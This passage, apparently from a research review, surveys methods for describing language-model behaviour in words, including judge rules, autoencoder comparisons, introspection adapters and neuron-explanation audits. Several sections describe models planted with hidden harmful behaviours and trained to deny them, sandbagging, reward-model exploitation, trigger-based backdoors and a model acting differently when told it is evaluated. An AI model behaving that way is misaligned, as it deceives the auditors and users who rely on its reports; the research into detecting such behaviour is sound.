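Gajcin and colleagues also present robustness to paraphrasing as a strength of GloVE's rules. When they pasted unrelated text around 100 prompts from the OpenAI moderation data, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. This robustness is a failure in a description of the judge, because a developer who read only the rules would not learn that padding a prompt can mislead the judge. If the judge and the rules were about equally accurate before the padding, as they were in the main comparison, they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the padded prompts.

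People had trouble using the rules to predict a judge's verdicts. Eighteen IBM employees received either GloVE's or GELPE's rules for a judge and predicted its verdicts on ten prompts from XSTest. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60 percent of the time and those with GELPE's 58 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant, although the GloVE group rated its rules as more useful.

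Other researchers describe judges with weighted concepts instead of a list of rules. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) have a language model identify concepts that distinguish the responses a judge prefers from those it rejects. A regression then estimates each concept's weight, in general and within a particular domain. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares ways of finding such concepts without starting from a list of suspected biases. Sparse autoencoders produced much more interpretable concepts than the alternatives and predicted the judges' preferences about as well.

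### Comparing models in words

Often a user only wants to know how a model's behaviour differs from another model's and doesn't need its complete rule. The method of Jiang and colleagues, which compares collections through the features of a sparse autoencoder, can be applied to two models' answers to the same prompts. A third language model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the answers, and the autoencoder works on that model's activations. The method can therefore compare closed models whose activations are unavailable outside the company.

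Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts from real users to Grok-4 and nine other recent models. Grok-4 ended its responses with an open offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than the next model, GPT-5, and was also much more likely to ask what the user meant. In another test, when they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, it wrote step-by-step analyses of programming problems 22 points more often than without that message. Telling it that it was "deployed in production" had a similar effect (18 points for a closely related description), so the change may come from almost any such message rather than from being tested in particular.

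The researchers looked for features of answers that became more common with each of five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Answers increasingly acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began to offer personalised follow-ups. The researchers also looked for features of prompts that became more closely tied to features of answers, and found such a link between role-play requests and treating objects as if they were alive. To test this link, they had GPT-4o write 185 new role-play prompts. Later generations treated objects as alive more often in response to these prompts, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

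### Tracing a phrase to its trigger

The search for linked features can also start from a model's training data. Jiang and colleagues applied it to Tulu-3, an open model that its developers made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of prompts and responses. They measured how strongly a feature *i* of the prompt and a feature *j* of the response go together by the *normalised pointwise mutual information*:

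NPMI = log(p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))) / −log p(i, j)

Suppose 400 of 10,000 pairs have the prompt feature, 300 have the response feature and 200 have both. If the two features were unrelated, about 12 pairs would have both. The NPMI is log(0.02 / 0.0012) / −log(0.02), or about 0.72. A value of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the features always occur together. The method then discards pairs of features with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because their connection is obvious.

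Across 10,000 of Tulu-3's training pairs, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompt were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the response. This was because many responses to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction that the developers had given to the language model that wrote those responses. When Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to find correlations in the same data, it did not find this one.

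That showed a pattern in the training data, but Tulu-3 might not have learned it. To test this, the researchers wrote new prompts that varied five properties of the original maths problems. Tulu-3 did produce the phrase, mainly when a problem had several parts and featured a character, and sometimes even for coding problems of that form. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned from the same base model, never produced it. The finding is useful because someone who had read only the training data would probably have expected the phrase only in maths answers.

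### What a sentence adds to reading samples

A user who reads 20 answers from each of two models will notice a habit that appears in half of one model's answers, but can easily miss smaller differences. Jiang and colleagues found that the language model LLaVA-Next was dismissive or sarcastic 5 percentage points more often than Vicuna-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from. In 20 answers from each, that is about one extra such answer. Once the difference is described in words, a verifier can check every answer for it, and anyone can write new prompts to test it, as the researchers did with Tulu-3. The description also gives a developer something specific to correct, such as a missing exception for cooking.

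These methods are much weaker at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. Jiang and colleagues also ignore any feature whose frequency differs by less than 3 percentage points between the two collections. This filter could miss dangerous advice that one model gave in 2 percent of its answers and the other never gave. Lowering the threshold would let in more differences that are due to chance.

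The autoencoder's dictionary also limits the search. About 4,000 of its features have no label, possibly because Goodfire, the company that trained it, removed many features related to harmful content, which are among those a safety check would need most.

Searching for linked features handles rare patterns better, because NPMI measures how strongly two features are associated and not just how common they are. In one test, researchers hid ten texts with unusual combinations of features, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The search found all the planted combinations, whereas a language model looking for correlations in the same texts found them in only some of ten reshuffled versions. But the search can only find combinations that appear in the sample. If a judge lets through any request containing a particular password, it would look normal in every test where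 the password doesn't appear.

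## Can a model state the rule it has learned?

The methods described so far sample a model's answers or measure its parts. A simpler approach is to ask the model what rule it has learned. Its answer might reveal a habit that no test triggered, such as obeying a secret password. Researchers have to check that answer like any other verbal rule, by comparing it with the model's behaviour.

### Following a rule without being able to state it

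*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) uses rules that can be stated in a few words. Its dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 types of rule, such as "contains a digit" or "starts with the word 'lizard'". Each input is a string of five words or digits. In one task, the model reads a list of strings labelled True or False and then labels a new string. In another, it reads such a list and states the rule.

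Grading the stated rule requires knowing which rule the model follows, and ordinary strings may not show this. If "dog" appears only in lower case, nobody can tell whether the model's rule also covers "DOG". Sherburn and colleagues therefore created 15 kinds of altered string. One kind replaces a word with its translation ("gato" for "cat"), and another replaces it with a similar word ("parisian" for "paris"). A model that still labels these strings correctly probably follows something close to the intended rule. But it could follow "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" instead of "contains 'lizard'", and tests would reveal the difference only if they included the made-up word.

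Each model then had to state the three rules on which it had labelled ordinary strings best. An answer that differed from the intended rule still counted as correct if it described the model's behaviour. The table gives percentages for three of the five models.

| Model | Altered strings labelled correctly | Right rule chosen from two | Rule stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
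| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |

The larger GPT-3 labelled altered strings almost as well as GPT-4 did, but it stated the rule correctly only 7 times out of 96. The three best rules differed between models, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4's high score doesn't show that it can observe its own workings, because the labelled strings were in its prompt and any capable reader could have worked out the rule from them.

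In another experiment, Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on ordinary and altered strings to teach it the rules. Before fine-tuning, it had labelled more than 90 percent of ordinary strings correctly for only 5 of the 29 types of rule. They kept the ten types that it learned best, on which its accuracy was above 90 percent for both kinds of string. When they asked it to state these rules, it failed on all 200 attempts. They then trained it on correct statements of nine types and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. It still scored zero on seven of the ten and exceeded 15 percent on only one.

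The fine-tuned model may not have learned exactly the intended rules. When the researchers left out of training the alteration that added formatting marks to the text, accuracy on strings altered that way exceeded 90 percent for only three of the ten types. That probably doesn't explain a score of zero, though, because the model also did poorly when it only had to choose the better of two rules.

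Sherburn and colleagues finished most of this work by June 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later experiments test slightly different things. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), models learned rules about the colour, size and shape of objects. GPT-4 had to state its rule before labelling new objects, and according to The Debrief, a news site, its labels were 96.3 percent consistent with the stated rule when the rule used only "and", "or" and "not". Because it stated the rule first, GPT-4 may just have been applying what it had written.

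*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on text games in which the player has to work out hidden rules. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task. For human players the correlation was 0.85. Some models may succeed by reusing examples they have already seen, without learning a rule they could state.

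### Does an explanation help to predict the next answer?

When a model assesses a patient or a job applicant, nobody knows its true rule, so there is no correct statement to compare with its explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test instead whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. For a question about heart disease, the test works like this:

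1. A model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision.
2. The program picks a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. Another language model, the observer, predicts what the first model will decide about the second patient. It makes one prediction from the first decision alone and one after reading the explanation as well.
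4. The first model decides about the second patient, and the program checks both predictions.

The *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observer is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.3. A negative value would mean the explanations mislead the observer.

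Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors.

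A model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so no explanation could have removed all of the errors. An observer who always knew the most likely answer of Qwen3-32B, an open model, would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent. Observers given the model's explanations reached 35.6 percent, less than half of that maximum.

Despite these averages, some explanations misled all five observers, who predicted wrongly after reading them. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, and they made up between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of the total, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Both choices kill the men, which the explanation does not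 mention. The NSG was only 6.0 percent on these moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8 percent on questions about diabetes.

The test covers yes-or-no questions, mostly about people described by a short list of features, and the models had no obvious reason to hide how they decided. Mayne and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to a model trying to obscure its reasoning, and that an average gain guarantees nothing about any particular explanation.

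### Could another model have written the explanation?

An explanation may help an observer even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. For example, any medically informed reader could give "older patients are at higher risk" as a sensible reason for a diagnosis. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell slightly in all five families, with the largest drop in GPT-5 (from 35.9 to 31.7 percent) and the smallest in Gemma 3 (from 35.0 to 33.2 percent).

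Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the difference might come from the private notes that reasoning models write before answering, but the Gemma 3 models write none and still showed an advantage. However, about nine tenths of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation, so most of what made the explanations useful did not require privileged knowledge.

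Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a self-report is evidence of inner access only if nobody could have produced it from the input alone. They re-examined a study in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the model's own activations. A simple classifier that received only the input words predicted the labels as well as the model did. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. They add that inner access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense, because a model's answer can depend on its internal states without the model representing anything about those states.

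One way to meet the first condition is to teach a model a rule it could not guess from general knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel describe a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts. The models reported these weights accurately.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked at when this ability appears. They trained models to make decisions for fictitious characters with hidden preferences. After sustained training on the decisions alone, some models began to report the preferences accurately. During training, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers of the network. This fits the idea that a model can report only information that is available to the parts of the network it already uses to produce sentences. Perhaps the fine-tuned GPT-3 had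 learned its rules in a form those parts could not use, but nobody has tested that.

Atkinson and colleagues also found a way to tell accurate reports from inaccurate ones without knowing the right answer. They estimated how much each part of a model contributes when the model makes a decision and when it reports its preferences. The two patterns of contributions were much more alike in the models that reported accurately. So far they have shown this only in their restricted setting.

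### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

Models don't reliably report what they have learned, so some researchers train them to do it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method meant to describe in words how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters. It trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters, while leaving the original ones unchanged.

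The method needs many models with known changes, so the researchers fine-tuned 4,760 versions of one base model, each to bring up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. For example, one version steered its answers towards basketball if the message opened with a "SEP code" starting with the right three digits. They attached the same adapter to 4,660 of these versions in turn and trained it until each version answered "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. They then tested the adapter on the other 100 versions, whose topics were not in its training.

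They did the same with versions that had learned about an invented news event from 100 different stories and had to state the headline the stories were based on. A language model rated each answer's similarity to the correct one on a five-point scale. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
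| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did very well on the kind of change it was trained on, and the topic adapter still scored at least 4.58 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. But neither adapter worked on the other kind of change. Goel and colleagues suspect the training data were too uniform.

The adapters could not name the triggers either. The researchers trained one to report the secret digits instead of the topic, and it got none of 100 right on any of the five models. They suggest this may be a harder problem. A program can check a password against a scrambled copy, so someone reading the program can see what the correct password does without being able to work it out. A report of the topic alone is faithful but incomplete, since an auditor would learn that the model has a hidden interest in basketball but not what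 triggers it.

### One adapter for many kinds of behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, apply the same idea to larger models and more varied behaviour. They trained their main adapter on about 100 versions of Llama 3.3 70B in each of six categories. One model refers to tidal pools whatever the topic, another adds errors when asked to correct spelling, and another plays down the risk of fire.

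Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers attach the adapter to most of the models and train it to describe each one's behaviour correctly. In the second, they apply it to the remaining tenth, and a language model grades its reports from 1 to 10. They then train the adapter to prefer reports graded 7 or higher over clearly worse ones, to discourage it from inventing behaviours.

The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models built by some of the same researchers. They had planted harmful behaviours in the models, such as quietly promoting a country's interests, and trained the models to deny these behaviours. An AI agent questions each model using one auditing tool and makes ten guesses, succeeding if any is right. It succeeded 59 percent of the time with the introspection adapter, 53 percent with the next-best tool, and 44 percent with the best tool that reads a model's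 internals. These figures measure the agent and tool together, so the adapter's own reports are right less often than 59 percent might suggest. Still, the adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

Another test used a model that had learned 52 behaviours that all exploit biases in a *reward model*, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. With the adapter, the model described 16 of the 52 over 100 questions, compared with two without it on the same questions. It never stated the aim behind the behaviours, which was to score well with the reward model. The adapter had been trained to name one behaviour per model, so it had not been trained to find a cause common to several.

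As with the secret codes, the adapter failed to report the condition in nine models that comply with harmful requests if the requests are encrypted. It identified the loss of refusals in seven of them at least once but never mentioned the encryption.

Most of the behaviour that matters in a released model was probably there before anyone trained an adapter. To test whether an adapter can describe such behaviour, the researchers trained new adapters on two models that already had a planted behaviour, without giving the adapters any information about it. The adapters named the behaviour in 8 and 10 percent of their reports, compared with 0 percent for the models without an adapter. When the researchers planted the same behaviours after training the adapters, the figures were 22 and 26 percent. The adapters therefore mainly report how a model differs from the one they were trained on.

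On new behaviours from familiar categories, the share of correct reports rose with model size, from 37.7 percent for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10 percent at every size. But on AuditBench, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model gave correct reports only 10.0 percent of the time, and training on more than five categories brought no further improvement. A new behaviour's similarity to the training examples seems to matter at least as much as model size.

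The grading was also fairly generous. The grader, a language model, was instructed to count "I sandbag on math problems" as a correct report of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on number theory. It was also instructed to accept a report that a model mentions animal welfare in every discussion when the model actually withholds information from users who might harm animals. Predictions of the model's behavior based on that report would often be wrong.

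### Reports of behaviours that are not there

An adapter trained only on models with planted behaviours may learn to report a behaviour every time. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter has a high rate of false reports. When they attach it to the base model, which has no planted behaviour, the adapter often describes behaviours from its training set.

Two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag give an idea of the scale. With an adapter that had seen examples of sandbagging, 33.0 percent of these models' responses claimed some form of it. So did 15.8 percent of the responses from AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Suppose an auditor believes that one model in 20 sandbags. After a single such claim, the probability that the model really does so is:

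(0.05 × 0.330) / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 0.10

The claim raises the probability only from 5 to about 10 percent. Repeating the question many times would help if every honest model stayed close to 15.8 percent, but Shenoy and colleagues had only a limited set of comparison models, none of them harmless. The claims mostly followed the pattern of the training examples, such as getting current events wrong unless the user supplies a password, and did not match what the two models do.

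An adapter's training examples also affect how readily it reports harm. When the researchers added models with a harmless role to the training set, correct reports on one group of AuditBench models fell from an average of 40.5 percent to 25.6 percent. They suggest that the harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour. Every model in AuditBench is harmful, so a bias towards predicting harm raises scores there, but it would probably produce more false alarms on ordinary models.

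*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes an independent test of introspection adapters on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. For some behaviours, every report was correct. For others, no report was correct, and more than 95 percent described a behaviour that the model did not have. An auditor who doesn't already know the behaviour cannot tell whether the reports are correct.

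Their alternative is to train a separate adapter for each model under examination. The method runs the model on its own fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and uses the average difference in activations between the two to represent what the model learned. It then trains the adapter to keep that difference present while the model answers general questions about itself. Another training term stops the model from acting out the behaviour when it should describe it, for example by answering in French when it should report that it switches to French.

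This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. Some reports described broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the training data. But the auditor needs the fine-tuning data, which outsiders often don't have. The training prompts also start the model's answer with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which presuppose that the model has something unusual to report.

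### Changes that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose a behaviour, trained a model to have it, and then asked the model to describe it. Developers often have to deal with behaviours that nobody intended. For example, fine-tuning a model on ordinary customer-service conversations can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though nothing in the data describes that change.

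Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They ran each model and its base model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A language model scored how far each response complied, and the change in the average score for each category showed whether fine-tuning had made the model safer or riskier there. They then trained adapters to report these changes and tested them on models not used in the training.

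They also designed an adapter they call delta-aware. A standard introspection adapter works only from the input to each layer. The delta-aware adapter also receives the change that fine-tuning makes to that layer's output, separately from the output of the original parameters.

The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" for unseen models, in percent. The first two columns of results are for the nine categories used in training, and the last two are for the other four.

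| Method | Qwen3-14B, trained categories | Gemma3-12B, trained categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Ask the model, no adapter | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
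| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

The standard adapter beat the constant answer in only one of the four columns. The delta-aware adapter beat it in all four, by seven or eight points in three and by less than one in the last. Accuracy overstates how well the constant answer does, because it can never identify the rarer changes. On the average F1 over the three answers, the constant answer scored 26.2 for Qwen3-14B in the trained categories and the delta-aware adapter scored 57.9. The classifier, which cannot produce text, scored slightly higher, at 61.4. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these results alone show no clear practical advantage for introspection adapters.

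The advantage would have to lie in the descriptions, so the researchers also trained adapters to write reports of 200 to 300 words on how a model's responses had changed. A language model compared these with ten reference reports, which another language model had written after reading the actual responses. Both adapters scored much higher than the models without one in every combination of base model and test, and the delta-aware adapter scored highest. Scores were lower in new categories. The only comparison was with models that had no training in writing such reports, so part of the improvement may come from learning what a typical report contains. A stricter test would give the judge a report about a different model and see how much lower it scores.

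## Can a description score well and still be false of the model?

Researchers score a description on a limited number of test cases, so a false description can do well if none of the cases exposes its mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from an audit of explanations that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL and that OpenAI scored by simulation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues looked only at high-scoring explanations, randomly sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, scored at least 0.8.

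### Testing an explanation in both directions

Huang and colleagues read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. The claim can fail in two ways, so they collected two sets of sentences for each neuron:

1. **Text that the explanation covers.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. If the neuron does not fire on one of them, the explanation covers too much.
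2. **Text that activates the neuron.** A program searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each one fits the explanation. If it does not, the explanation covers too little.

A manual check found more than 95 percent of the sentences valid, and the wrong or ambiguous ones were removed. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the words that the explanations covered (precision), and the explanations covered only 50 percent of the words on which the neurons fired (recall). The average F1 was 0.56.

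As a baseline, the researchers tested each explanation on a randomly chosen neuron, which gave an F1 of 0.00. The explanations therefore contain information about their own neurons, but far less than a score of 0.8 suggests. Some of the gap may come from the test, which counts any activation above zero as firing. GPT-4 wrote the explanations from the strongest activations, so this probably lowers recall. The test also gives rare words as much weight as common ones, so precision on ordinary text could be higher.

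The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1 across 300 explanations, all of which scored between 0.8 and 1. Among explanations that score this high, the score does not help in choosing the more accurate ones. Correlations within such a narrow range are usually weak, so the result does not show that an explanation with a score of 0.2 is as good as one with 0.9.

Some of the errors were systematic. One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it failed to fire on days that did not follow "on". Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron responded about as strongly when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, such as "minor" with "major". They found such errors in at least 6 of the 100 explanations they inspected. More often,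 a neuron fired on a second group of words unrelated to its explanation.

A concept may also be spread over several neurons. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues took the neurons whose explanations were most similar in meaning and fitted a weighted sum of their activations to predict which words an explanation covers. They did the same with random neurons. The table gives the average F1.

| Neurons | Chosen by explanation | Chosen at random |
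|---|---|---|
| 1, no fitting | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1, fitted | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 4, fitted | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, fitted | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The best figure in the table is the least informative, because sixteen random neurons do almost as well as sixteen whose explanations match the concept. The fitting can extract the concept from nearly any group of that size.

### An error the score almost never catches

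Huang and colleagues explain how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". If the two years are weighted equally, the explanation's precision is only 0.5.

OpenAI's score uses ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. The strong excerpts contain "2000", so GPT-4 predicts them correctly. The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If a share *p* of the corpus contains it, the probability of that is:

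1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that five random excerpts include one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent, so the mistake leaves the score unchanged about 199 times out of 200. EleutherAI's detection test uses 20 random excerpts, which raises the chance only to about 2 percent. To have a 95 percent chance, a tester would need about 3,000 random excerpts for every neuron, and a single wrong prediction among so many would hardly change the score.

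The two-way test finds the error easily because GPT-3.5 writes sentences from the explanation itself. If each sentence has a 50% chance of containing "2001", the chance that none of the 20 contains it is about one in a million. The source of the test cases matters much more here than their number. Researchers still use the older design, though. The 2025 study *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, scores features on five strongly activating and five random fragments.

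### Swapping a neuron's value

A neuron can respond to years without the model using it for anything that involves years. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a second test, which checks whether a neuron carries the concept in its explanation to the model's output. Their illustration uses a neuron with the explanation "years":

1. Give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
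2. Give the model "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one while the model runs.
3. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a form that matters for this task.

For the experiments, they chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 27 percent of OpenAI's explanations. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL already performed correctly, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons by the scores of the explanations that matched the concept, then swapped the values of the top 1 percent, the top 6 percent, and so on up to all of them.

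On most tasks, swapping the neurons that the explanations picked out changed the answers about as often as swapping random neurons. The explanations did better than chance only on numbers. A simpler method, which ignores the explanations and picks neurons that fire only on the relevant words, did far better on every task. It had some advantage because it used the neurons' activations on the test inputs.

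Swapping whole layers of neurons in GPT-2 XL strongly affected its answers, and in the first layer a fifth of the neurons accounted for 80 percent of the effect. But the researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough. An explanation may therefore be right about what activates a neuron even if the swap fails, because other neurons may carry the same information. Still, a developer who edited GPT-2 XL by following these explanations would mostly do no better than by picking neurons at random.

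### Many sentences fit the same test

The neuron that fires on "2000" illustrates a general problem that philosophers call *underdetermination*. The results of any finite test are compatible with many different rules. If every link in a set of test messages begins with "http", then "contains a link", "contains 'http'" and "contains a colon followed by two slashes" give identical answers on all of them. Accuracy, F1 and correlation depend only on those answers, so no scoring formula can distinguish the three rules.

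More test cases help distinguish two rules only if the rules disagree often enough for a disagreement to appear in the tests. If they disagree on a share *d* of all inputs, the probability that they agree on all *n* random inputs is (1 − d)ⁿ. Researchers usually prefer the simplest rule that fits, which is sensible without other evidence, but a trained network may not have learned the simplest rule.

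We can measure the problem exactly only when we can list every input. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) uses an invented rule for accepting electronic parts for spacecraft. Each part has a few properties, such as its tolerance for radiation and cold, which gives 124,416 possible parts per manufacturer. The published rule is wrong for some manufacturers, and the task is to correct it from a small number of test records.

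In a pilot, a language model received the published rule and one manufacturer's records, then decided whether to accept 60 other parts. Over six such requests, it was right on 347 of 360 parts. However, O'Hare found that rules differing on thousands of possible parts scored alike on 60. If two rules disagree on 2,500 of one manufacturer's parts, or 2 percent of them, a random sample of 60 would show no disagreement about 30 percent of the time. The 60 parts used came from near the boundary between accepting and rejecting, which should have made differences easier to find.

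O'Hare also sent the model the same request twice. It made the same 60 decisions both times, but the rules it stated differed on 450 possible parts. Testing the two rules only on those decisions would have given no reason to prefer either. This finding comes from one pair of calls, and all the accuracy results come from artificial data in a company preprint by a single author.

In a further trial, O'Hare gave a language model a program that checks its proposed rule and returns any errors for it to correct. The model's first rule fitted all 30 records, so the program returned no errors and the search stopped. The published rule got two of those records wrong, but on all of the manufacturer's possible parts it made 2,394 errors, slightly fewer than the new rule's 2,517. O'Hare ran this on only one case, but any search that ends when a description fits its examples can have the same result.

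### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

If the labels for a network's features describe what it has learned, then labels for the features of an untrained network, whose parameters are still random, should score badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

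They trained sparse autoencoders on three kinds of network. The first was the ordinary trained model. The second had random parameters, either from before training or drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones. The third was a control: the trained model with each word replaced by a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features and was used for the fuzzing test on them.

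In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did noticeably worse. The average score is therefore weak evidence of whether a large network has learned anything.

The labels may still be correct. A random network transforms the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires only on "file". "The word 'file'" is then a true description of the feature, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network learned in training.

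Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained models from random ones. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which is higher when the activation is more spread out. A feature that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random ones, it was usually lower and did not rise.

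The replies to this study mostly accept its measurements but dispute what they imply. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion, one participant pointed out that Anthropic had compared a trained and a random one-layer model in 2023. Many of the random model's features fired on a single token, and Anthropic could make little sense of the rest. Single-token features are the easiest to label, so they can give a random network a high average score. Another participant, summarising replies from researchers, said the results were valid but partly a product of the scoring procedure.

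*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also compares features from a trained model with features from a random one. The trained model's features scored slightly higher on labels. At detecting abstract concepts, the random model's features did about as well as its raw activations or worse, so the autoencoder added nothing. Its researchers warn against concluding that the label score is a poor measure. The warning is fair if the score only has to show that a label matches its feature, but many studies have used it as evidence that the features are meaningful parts of the model.

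*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 with the detection test and again found high scores for a random network. It suggests also training the autoencoder several times from different random starting points and checking which features recur. The random network's features were not reproducible, even though their labels scored well.

### Randomising the dictionary

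Another control keeps the trained model and randomises the autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction each feature contributes to the rebuilt activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a looser version, called soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

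These baselines came very close to ordinary autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The label score, the accuracy of a detection test on 200 features, was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders. For detecting concepts with single features, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. In a causal editing test, the researchers changed features to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others intact, such as the language its people speak. The baselines scored 0.73 and the ordinary autoencoders 0.72.

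The closest matches came from the soft-frozen version, which is not really random. Training can still change its directions a lot, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. The strictly frozen versions did worse. Causal editing scored between 0.57 and 0.62 with a frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features had label scores above 0.7.

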